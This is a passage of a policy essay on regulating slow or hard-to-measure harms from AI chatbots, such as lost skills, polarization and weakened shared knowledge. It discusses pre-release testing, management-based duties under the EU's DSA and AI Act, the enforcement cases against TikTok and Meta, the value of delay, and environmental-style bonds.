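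In the model, the chance of learning anything from a test on m people is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people that guarantees an answer and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the best number of people to test on rises with the square of the value of a decisive test. The developer values the test 1.19 times as much as society does, so it would test on about 1.41 times as many people as it should, as long as both numbers are below κ. The regulator could correct this by charging optimistic developers more, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

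### Test first, then approve

Guerreiro and colleagues derive a two-stage policy. If a product's expected benefits exceed its expected harm, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it permits a test and caps the number of users, based on its own estimate of the risk. After the test, the regulator either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer wants at least as many testers as the cap allows and will therefore test on exactly that number. The cap also works when the developer could not pay for a disaster, because it does not rely on payment afterwards. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that broke the cap would have the same effect, but it would act as a penalty rather than a price.

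Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, but the developer could be right. If the true chance of harm is 5%, an outright ban forgoes a release worth 7 on average. Requiring a test would lose much less, since a harmless product passes and goes on sale later. This is a good argument for testing over banning, provided the test can give a clear answer.

The regulator still needs to estimate the benefits, the expected harm and how much a test of a given size will reveal. These estimates can be rougher than those needed to set a tax, because the regulator only has to judge whether a product falls above or below a threshold. But an official who could not say whether a chatbot increases or reduces polarization would struggle to judge even that.

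Lost skills widen the gap between the developer's interests and society's. If users overlook the harm they do to themselves, they will pay full price for a product that weakens their abilities, and the developer will see no sign of the harm in its sales.

Financial regulators have used similar trials since Britain set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks before a wider release, though no regulator had ordered it to. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes in Article 57 and tests under real-world conditions in Article 60, but neither article generally requires a chatbot to pass such a test before public release.

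### Can a short test find a slow harm?

In the two-stage model, the chance of learning about a risk depends on how many people take part in the test, not on how long it lasts. The harm during the test equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero. A short test can therefore mislead the regulator, but it is as likely to exaggerate the danger as to understate it. When harms develop slowly, however, a short test will nearly always understate them.

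A larger test can sometimes make up for a shorter one. Suppose using an AI system lowers people's unaided exam scores by one point a year, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, researchers would need roughly these numbers:

| Length of test | Decline so far | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 points | 100,000 |
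| 1 year | 1 point | 6,300 |
| 5 years | 5 points | 250 |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the three-month test if it could persuade 200,000 people to take an exam and half of them to go without the product. But the calculation assumes that the decline starts on the first day and continues steadily. If skills hold up for two years and then fall, a three-month test won't detect the decline, however many people take part. It would also miss trainees who never become experts, because even without AI it takes years to see whether a trainee becomes one.

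Tests before release can miss harms that take longer to appear than the tests last, as drug regulators have found. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, when a trial of about 2,600 patients linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The company reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. The EU's AI Act normally limits real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox to six months, with one extension of another six.

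Tests on randomly chosen individuals can also miss harms that pass through other people. If 1% of programmers test a new chatbot, a public forum loses at most about 1% of its contributors, which nobody would notice among its usual ups and downs. Such a test would miss effects of this kind on politics too, as the feed experiments did. Releasing the product to whole towns or countries first could reveal these effects, but the regulator would then have perhaps 20 communities to compare instead of a million users. The comparison would also require that people in the other communities not get the product elsewhere.

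*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that some scholars prefer setting rules in advance over relying on lawsuits, partly because AI's harms may be latent, existing as a risk before anyone can show an injury. This is a fair criticism of lawsuits, but pre-release tests can miss latent harms for the same reason. Tran argues that even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system, particularly when the system keeps changing.

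Longer tests would not fully solve this, because companies replace their models within months. A five-year trial would end after people had stopped using the model it tested. Researchers would learn more by testing features that last from one model to the next, such as whether an AI tutor gives hints or answers. The results could inform the default setting for later models.

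## Duties to assess and manage risk

A regulator can require a company that replaces its models every few months to keep checking for harm, whichever model it is running. Under this approach, called management-based regulation, each firm has to work out what could go wrong with its own product, decide what to do about it, keep records and let someone inspect them. The regulation does not prescribe a design, as a technology standard does, or a result. A firm can breach these process duties even if no one proves harm.

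If a law of this kind covered a company that sells a tutoring chatbot to schools, the company would first list the ways the tutor might weaken students' skills, such as by supplying finished answers. It might then set the tutor to give hints by default. Each term it would test a sample of students working without the tutor, and it would change the software if their scores fell. Engineers call this cycle plan-do-check-act. An inspector who found that the company had skipped the tests could fine it without knowing how many students had lost which skills or what those skills were worth, because the fine would penalize the company for skipping the tests rather than charge it for the harm.

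### Leashes and guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue for regulating AI this way. They compare it to putting a dog on a leash, which lets the dog explore but requires its owner to keep hold. Guardrails work because engineers know where the road goes, but AI has too many uses, and they change too quickly, for a regulator to know in advance what to forbid. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop an AI system from discriminating, because the system could infer race from postcodes. The ban could even prevent developers from checking for discrimination.

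They think fixed rules can still work for narrow, well-understood problems. An AI braking system can undergo the same test as any other brakes, and a law could require chatbots to direct users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line. For ill-defined or hidden harms, they think management-based regulation may be the only practical option, because it requires firms to define the harm and look for it.

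A duty to assess risk shifts the measurement problem to the company without solving it. A platform that has to assess its effect on political hostility still lacks a baseline from before social media. But it can run experiments on millions of its own users, while outside researchers need its cooperation or workarounds such as browser extensions.

### Pollution plans

Fourteen US states passed laws in the 1990s that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants, some covered by such laws and some not. The covered plants made larger cuts in the total weight of their toxic releases and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes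 affected toxic releases.

Both results depend on what plants reported, and a plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds. A plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,000, then cuts its use to 9,900. If its releases fall in proportion, it still releases about 943 pounds, but its reported releases drop to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, examined this problem in Massachusetts. According to a research summary from the EPA, the thresholds may explain up to 40% of the fall in that state's reported releases. Comparing states removes some of this error, but not all of it if the planning laws led more plants to drop below the threshold.

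Massachusetts required plants to write plans but not to carry them out. One likely reason this weak duty could work is that wasted chemicals cost money, so a manager who looked for leaks could find savings. An AI company that discovers its chatbot is drawing programmers away from public forums saves nothing by fixing the problem, and may lose customers. Planning alone would therefore probably do less to protect shared knowledge than it did to reduce pollution.

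Voluntary planning has a worse record. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme requires members to assess accident risks, write emergency plans and train staff. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical firms. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members who ignored its rules.

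### Food safety and impact statements

Food companies must identify where germs could contaminate a product, control those points and keep records. Coglianese and Crum cite a study by Minor and Parrett that found illness fell after the US government extended this system to juice. But the juice rule also required producers to cut the most dangerous germs by a factor of 100,000, so the fall does not show what planning would have achieved without a measurable target.

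The meat and poultry rule of 1996 required plants to have safety plans and meet a limit on salmonella. Before the rule, about 20% of chicken carcasses in the government's survey carried the bacteria. The share of positive tests was down to 11.5% by 2002 but rose to 16.3% by 2005. In December 2001, a federal appeals court had ruled in a case about a beef plant that the Agriculture Department could not shut a plant merely for failing the salmonella limit, though the timing does not prove that the ruling caused the rise. Plants still had their plans during the rise, and officials noticed it only because they were still testing for salmonella.

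Since 1970, US government agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Supreme Court has held that the law requires an agency to consider the damage, but that the agency may still go ahead. The 1,276 statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and limited most statements to 150 pages.

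It is hard to tell what environmental impact statements achieved, because the requirement to write them applied to every US federal agency at once, leaving no exempt agencies for comparison. Researchers can still check the forecasts in the statements against what later happened. In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Culhane and his colleagues did this for 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but many were too vague to be clearly right. A company asked to predict its chatbot's effect on public debate could also make its predictions too vague to be proved wrong.

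### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies a similar cycle to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must identify and assess "systemic risks" from their design, algorithms and use, including negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, minors and mental well-being. The law, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires an assessment at least once a year and before a company introduces certain new features. The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks.

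Each company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. According to a Council of the EU document, companies must also publish reports on their assessments and give approved researchers access to data. The audit rules on EUR-Lex require a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the auditor has missed no errors or omissions.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) puts TikTok's 2025 turnover at more than €30 billion, which would make the maximum fine at least €1.8 billion. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) instead applies the 6% to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped to take in as much as $186 billion. The maximum would then be about $11 billion. In both cases, the maximum depends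 on the company's size and not on how much harm it did.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Its screen-time tools were also too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations.

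On July 10, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made the same two accusations against Meta, that it had inadequately assessed and mitigated risks. The Commission therefore does not have to show how many people the apps made ill or put a monetary value on their suffering, as the Los Angeles jury had to do for one woman's injury.

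On November 6 the Commission issued its third preliminary finding of the year against TikTok, over "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches a few sad videos gets many more. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Such a video may be harmful only as part of a long series, so a tax on each harmful post, or a rule requiring its removal, would miss it.

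Proving that an assessment was poor still took a lot of evidence. In the TikTok case, officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years building testing systems, obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based regulation spares regulators from having to know as much as every firm. That may be true when regulators write the law, but they needed much of that knowledge to enforce it against TikTok.

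TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", Stokel-Walker reports, and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Both companies can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before it makes a final decision.

### When ChatGPT has to comply

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to face the DSA's strictest duties. Press reports disagree about when those duties begin. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (MLex, 2026) give OpenAI's deadline as the end of November, while *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives it as the end of December.

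The end of November is almost certainly the wrong deadline. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the companies four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". If OpenAI received its notice on the day of the announcement, the four months end on December 31, which fits both later dates. OpenAI therefore does not yet have to meet these duties in early December 2026.

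The designation may also cover less of ChatGPT than it appears to. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million users OpenAI declared are users of its search function, and that ChatGPT does not search the web in many conversations. They think ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled this. If the Commission decides that ordinary chat does not count, OpenAI might not have to assess the risks of ChatGPT flattering a user's political views or writing a student's essay.

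Access to data may be the most useful part of the DSA for studying shared knowledge. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. Researchers will be able to request similar data from OpenAI. They could compare the questions people ask ChatGPT with those that have disappeared from public forums, although forum records would still not show who would have answered them.

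### The AI Act and its code of practice

Outlook Business' *ChatGPT enters EU's tougher digital rulebook* notes that OpenAI already has risk-management obligations under the EU's AI Act. For high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring and education, the Act describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts as long as the system is in use. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse and how much users are likely to know about the system.

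Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and "harmful manipulation". The last covers the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include threats to public mental health and democratic processes. Meta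 declined to sign when the code came out, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| Suspected harm | Does the DSA require an assessment? | Does the AI Act's code require one? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened shared knowledge | Perhaps, through media pluralism and freedom of information | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |
| Polarization | Probably, as a negative effect on civic discourse | Yes if it results from large-scale manipulation, otherwise only if the developer identifies it |
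| Lost skills | Probably not, unless they affect well-being or children's rights | Only if the developer identifies them as a systemic risk |

The AI Act also ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but less advanced chatbots can answer the basic programming questions that people used to ask on Stack Overflow.

### Risk-management duties in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A slow loss of skills could cost much more than that yet fall outside the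 definition because it is not a single incident.

California's law on companion chatbots addresses hard-to-measure harms more directly. It requires operators to remind minors to take breaks, and to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order called for AI risk management, mainly by government agencies, but President Trump rescinded it, as Coglianese and Crum note.

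### Compliance on paper

The most common criticism of process duties is that firms will produce documents without reducing the risk. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions" and recommend audits by regulators or other outsiders. But an auditor who checks only that a company wrote a plan, approved it and filed it on time will not notice if the company has failed to reduce the risk.

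Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok gave a single set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks" in its risk report for 2025. This category includes overuse, dangerous challenges and repeated exposure to similar videos (rabbit holes). TikTok rated it medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. A reader cannot tell from these ratings whether the safeguards reduced the risk from rabbit holes or another risk in the category.

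The evidence TikTok gave for the lower rating was also irrelevant. Its main safeguard spaces out similar videos that are allowed on the platform but may do harm when a user sees many of them. But the company cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these removals do not show whether a user still gets a fifth allowed video on the same theme. The report did not state how much repetition TikTok tolerated, and it assessed tools for users by how many people adopted them, not by whether they worked.

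Isola could find these faults because the DSA made TikTok publish the report. This partly answers the criticism, since even a poor assessment gives outsiders something to check. Requiring TikTok to measure the result would answer it better. TikTok could report how often it shows a user five similar videos about sadness in a row, which it can count even though nobody can put a price on the harm.

### A reason not to look

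A company may also avoid discovering a harm that it would then have to fix. Suppose a study costs €2 million and has a 40% chance of finding a problem that would cost €50 million to fix. The company's expected cost of running the study is 2 + 0.4 × 50, or €22 million. If the law punishes only companies that knew of a risk and ignored it, the company pays nothing if it skips the study.

A fine for failing to look for harms gives companies a reason to look only if it is large enough to make up for the chance that the regulator never notices the failure.

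| Chance that the regulator penalises a company for not looking | Smallest fine that makes looking cheaper |
|---|---|
| 50% | €44 million |
| 10% | €220 million |
| 1% | €2.2 billion |

For a fine of €1.8 billion, the maximum based on TikTok's own turnover, a chance of just over 1.2% would be enough. Actual fines may be much lower. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA. If companies expected a fine of that size, the chance would have to be at least 18%.

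### Who decides what counts as a risk

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit every year. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits at 391 employers soon after the law took effect and found only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. A process duty can therefore fail at the first step, when a company decides whether the duty applies to it.

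A company that accepts that these duties apply to it can still choose a test that makes its product look safer. A developer assessing manipulation could in good faith run either of the tests that Velez and colleagues used, eight weeks of covert persuasion or one openly persuasive conversation, and reach very different conclusions depending on which it chose. If regulators required every company to run the same few tests, they could at least compare the results.

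Companies may already have better evidence than they put in their reports. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok had a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death does not establish that the changes would have saved him, but comparing the control group with other users would help answer the question that the Commission accuses TikTok of neglecting. A duty to assess risks should therefore require companies to disclose such experiments, and should limit the withholding of safeguards from people who do not know they are in an experiment.

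### Vague duties

The DSA does not mention infinite scroll or define addictive design. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the Commission's case against Meta therefore has a weak legal basis, because companies must be able to tell what a law requires before they are punished for breaking it. A duty to reduce systemic risks is much less specific than an order to switch off autoplay by default. In 2025, in a case brought by Amazon, the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as a large-scale danger to society and declined to define it by measurable criteria.

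According to the Verfassungsblog essay, the preliminary findings serve mainly to give the Commission leverage in negotiations. In the X case, the final decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. A similar delay would put a decision on TikTok's addictive design in mid-2027 and one on Meta's at the end of that year, with appeals to follow. The TikTok and Meta cases could take even longer because an inadequate risk assessment is harder to prove than the breaches for which the Commission fined X: misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data.

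Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that has to cover harms nobody has identified yet. Negligence law also requires "reasonable" care without listing every precaution, but this is workable because courts have decided many cases. There are few decisions under the DSA so far. The essay proposes that the Commission publish guidelines before it enforces the duties, which the DSA allows. The Commission did this for election risks in 2024, in guidelines that covered generative AI, and it could do the same for addictive design.

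More precise rules would also be easier to evade. Officials told reporters that they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot adjust their systems to pass. The Commission could publish what it expects a platform to achieve, such as fewer long runs of similar videos, while keeping the exact test secret.

Enforcing a vague duty can also help legislators write a clearer one. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement. According to Martin, officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The rule would also bind TikTok's competitors, which avoids the problem that led the New Mexico judge not to restrict Meta's autoplay.

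### The cost to small companies

An assessment costs much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion. If the assessment and its audit cost €2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in €10 billion and 20% for one that takes in €10 million. A rule that covered both could leave the market to the largest companies, which may have the most influence over public debate.

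The DSA avoids this by applying its strictest duties only to services with more than 45 million users. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 designated services. But the number of users doesn't measure ability to pay. The list in Rijo's report includes the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which must spend donations on assessments and audits. Rijo also notes that Roblox exceeded the threshold by only 1.6 million users, and that a service can lose its designation if it falls below the threshold. Companies near the threshold therefore have some reason to stay under it or to count their users conservatively.

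The threshold also excludes small companies whose products may be dangerous. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, too few for designation even if all had lived in the EU. Coglianese and Crum would base the strictness of the duties on how much harm a product could do and on the company's past record. Under their approach, a small developer of companion chatbots for teenagers might have to run a few tests that the regulator had designed and paid for. A charity that runs an encyclopedia could submit a much shorter assessment than TikTok's.

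## Delay, bonds and public upkeep when harm may be irreversible

If yearly tests show that a company's tutoring chatbot weakens students' skills, the company can change the chatbot, but it cannot give last year's students the practice they missed. When a harm may be permanent, a government can delay the product until it knows more, or make the company deposit money in case the harm occurs. The government can also pay to maintain whatever might be lost.

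### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to postpone a decision that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. If the land stays wild this year, people can still build on it next year, but once they build, they cannot make it wild again.

Suppose an AI product is worth 10 units to society in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful and people are using it in the second period, it does 50 units of damage then.

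| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |
| Wait, learn whether it is harmful, and deploy only if it is safe | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Deploy now, learn, and withdraw it if it is harmful | 10 + 0.7 × 10 | 17 |
| Wait but learn nothing | Never deploy | 0 |

In the last row, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 15, or −5, so the best choice is not to deploy at all.

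Waiting and learning is worth 2 more than irreversible deployment, even though society gives up a period of benefits. The calculation uses plain averages, so this holds for a government that is indifferent to risk. If the chance of harm were below 25%, deploying at once would be better.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two figures economists use for the value of waiting. The first is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, which is 7 here. The second is the net gain from postponing, which is 2. A government choosing between waiting and deploying needs the second figure.

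Research may also miss a harm. If a study during the waiting period would detect a real harm only half the time, waiting is worth just 1, because society will sometimes deploy a harmful product after the wait. The study would have to detect five in six real harms for waiting to be worth as much as deploying at once, and short tests are unlikely to detect that large a share of slow harms.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about the extreme case, where delay gains nothing because nobody can resolve the ignorance. It also describes one of the few attempts to measure the value of waiting, a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. The study found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right mattered much more.

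### Slower adoption or faster learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that raises growth but may prove disastrous, and some that switch cannot go back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the industries with the least to lose should switch first and the others should follow gradually.

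Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate their model by assuming that the chance of disaster starts at 20%, that a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if it is coming, and that half of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower for the more powerful technology because its misuse does more damage. They got the 20% by doubling AI experts' median estimate of existential risk in a survey, so these timescales show how the model works and are not forecasts.

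In this model, twenty years with no observed disaster reduce the estimated chance of disaster from 20% to about 8%. This assumes that people would have noticed a disaster. If there is only an even chance that they would, the estimate falls only to about 15%. A slow loss of skills or shared knowledge could easily go unnoticed for twenty years.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that society may learn nothing by waiting. If people can learn about a harm only by using the product, waiting is worth 0 in the example instead of 7, while deploying the product and withdrawing it if necessary is still worth 17. He thinks laboratory research can find a product's direct effects but not its effects once everyone has adjusted to it. For instance, AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, and later give them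 better ways to learn.

A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports his argument. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

The figure of 17 holds only if the warning comes before the harm. If a harmful product also does 50 units of damage in the first period, deploying and then withdrawing is worth 10 − 15 + 7, or 2. That is better than never deploying, but worse than waiting if research can reveal the harm beforehand.

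Gans accepts that irreversibility weakens the case for speed. A government that would otherwise have allowed full adoption should hold back a little, but one that would have allowed none may still gain from a limited trial. In the example, a trial on a tenth of users that always reveals whether the product is harmful is worth 6.8, even if those users can never give the product up. That is almost as much as finding out without anyone using the product. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments of this kind instead of a pause.

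Rapid adoption can also make harm harder to detect, because it leaves few non-users to compare users with. In a study of a fixed number of people, a comparison gives the most information when half of them use the product. If 95% use it, the comparison gives only about a fifth as much. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and researchers still disagree about how much it reduced activity on Stack Overflow in its first months. A government that wants to learn about a product's harms from its use should therefore stagger the release.

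Gans's approach best suits hostile posts in social media feeds, because a platform can change its feed overnight and Piccardi and colleagues found that the effect on users reversed when the treatment did. It is least suited to shared knowledge, because the loss might show only after most people had changed their habits and, if the knowledge-collapse model is right, could by then be past a tipping point. For lost skills, a country could let some hospitals or schools adopt AI several years before the rest.

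In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use and learning from the passage of time in one model. The regulator caps how far a company can expand a technology in each period, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays nothing. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how much of the harm it ignores. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through. The proof does not determine where to set the cap, which they leave to democratic debate.

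Koh and Sanguanmoo also think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems now seems premature. In their view, more powerful systems have taught people a great deal and have not caused significant harm. Three years without visible damage is good evidence against a sudden disaster in that period, but weak evidence about the loss of skills, which may take decades.

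### What precaution costs

Under the precautionary principle, governments should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. In the version adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions forbid an activity until its promoters show that it is safe.

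The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict version forbids everything, because refusing a technology is also risky. If AI helps doctors as much as it did in the American colonoscopy data, a hospital that performs 10,000 examinations a year would miss growths in about 490 patients by waiting a year to adopt it. Either choice can also have irreversible effects. A student cannot repeat a year spent without a good AI tutor, or a year in which the tutor did all the work.

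The benefits lost by waiting can be much larger than the harm avoided. If the chance of harm in the two-period example were 5% instead of 30%, irreversible deployment would be worth 17.5 units and waiting would be worth 9.5, or 8 units less.

The prospect of regulation can also discourage invention. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Patents are only a rough measure of innovation, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous, but patients would not have known about any that could have helped them.

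The strict version also sets a test that some harmless products could never pass. For example, no company could prove that its chatbot will not make politics more hostile over twenty years. Acemoglu and Lensman's approach does not require such proof, because an industry can adopt the technology once the estimated risk is low enough relative to the benefit. This is a much better form of precaution, although someone still has to estimate the risk.

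### A deposit against the worst plausible loss

A government can also let a company sell its product while holding the company's money against possible damage. Perrings (1989) proposed this in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* for activities so new that nobody can calculate the probability of harm. A regulator decides on the worst believable loss and requires the company to deposit that amount, called an environmental bond. As research rules out the worst outcomes, the regulator lowers the bond and refunds the difference. The idea grew out of refundable deposits, such as those on bottles, which reward people for returning a bottle without anyone having to catch litterers.

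Suppose an AI company has to deposit $500 million on which it could have earned 5%, so the bond costs it $25 million a year. If a $10 million study persuades the regulator to cut the bond to $100 million, the company saves $20 million a year. A company that can be punished only for harms it knew about may prefer not to look for them, but a bond gives it a reason to look, because the deposit stays large while the harms are uncertain. Perrings also wanted the interest on the deposit to fund public research, which could help check the company's own studies, since the company would still prefer to publish only the reassuring ones.

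The deposit also solves the judgment-proof problem, because the regulator already holds the money if the company goes bankrupt. Costanza and Perrings argue in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* that ordinary environmental regulation leads to legal confrontation and obfuscation, and that a bond would fit better with the market signals companies already respond to. Cornwell and Costanza (1994) tested a flexible bond with an interactive computer game, but not on companies with their own money at stake.

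### Mines and wetlands

Governments have long required mining companies to post bonds that pay for restoring the land if the companies fail to do it. UC Davis School of Law (2023) reports that these bonds are often too small to cover the cost. Some US states also let large coal companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay without depositing anything. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody all went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, with more than $2 billion in self-bonds outstanding between them.

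Bonds can also expire too early. Developers who destroy a wetland in the United States may have to build a new one and provide a financial guarantee that it will work. UC Davis School of Law notes the guarantee generally lasts only five to ten years, too short to tell whether the new wetland has succeeded. A bond for lost medical skills would have to last much longer, because the doctors who trained without AI may take thirty years to retire.

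Bonds are still useful despite these failures, because even an inadequate bond leaves the public with a smaller bill than no bond would. Boyd reviewed US financial assurance rules and found that abandoned environmental obligations were common, but that the rules significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery.

### Who would set the sum for AI?

An engineer can estimate the cost of filling in a mine and replanting the surface. Australia's New South Wales Environment Protection Authority can require an independent assessment of such costs before it sets a financial guarantee, according to its *Financial assurance consultation report*. No comparable expert could estimate the cost of the worst plausible loss of shared knowledge.

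The size of the bond would determine its effect. At 5%, a $1 trillion bond would cost a company $50 billion a year, which for most companies would amount to a ban. A $10 million bond would cost $500,000 a year, which a large company would hardly notice. Perrings wanted regulators to judge the worst case by how surprised they would be if it happened. He observed that Chernobyl changed how believable people found a nuclear meltdown, whether or not it changed the probability. One alarming news story could raise the size of an AI bond in the same way.

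The regulator would also need a rule for returning the deposits. If useful posts on public forums fell by half, every AI company would blame the others, and keeping all the deposits would punish some companies for what others did. A steady number of useful posts would not prove that AI was harmless.

A bond is more practical when it covers the cost of a specific repair. For example, a hospital might worry that its supplier of diagnostic AI will go out of business after its doctors have come to depend on the software. The supplier could deposit enough money to retrain them. If there were 500 doctors and retraining cost $20,000 each, the bond would be $10 million. An independent assessor could check both numbers, and nobody would have to put a price on the doctors' lost skill.

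### Public upkeep

Public upkeep means paying to maintain something that might be lost, without first establishing who or what is damaging it. A government can fund a library of reliable medical information without estimating how many readers it is losing to AI chatbots rather than to social media or other causes. It still has to judge that the library is worth keeping and that money will help.

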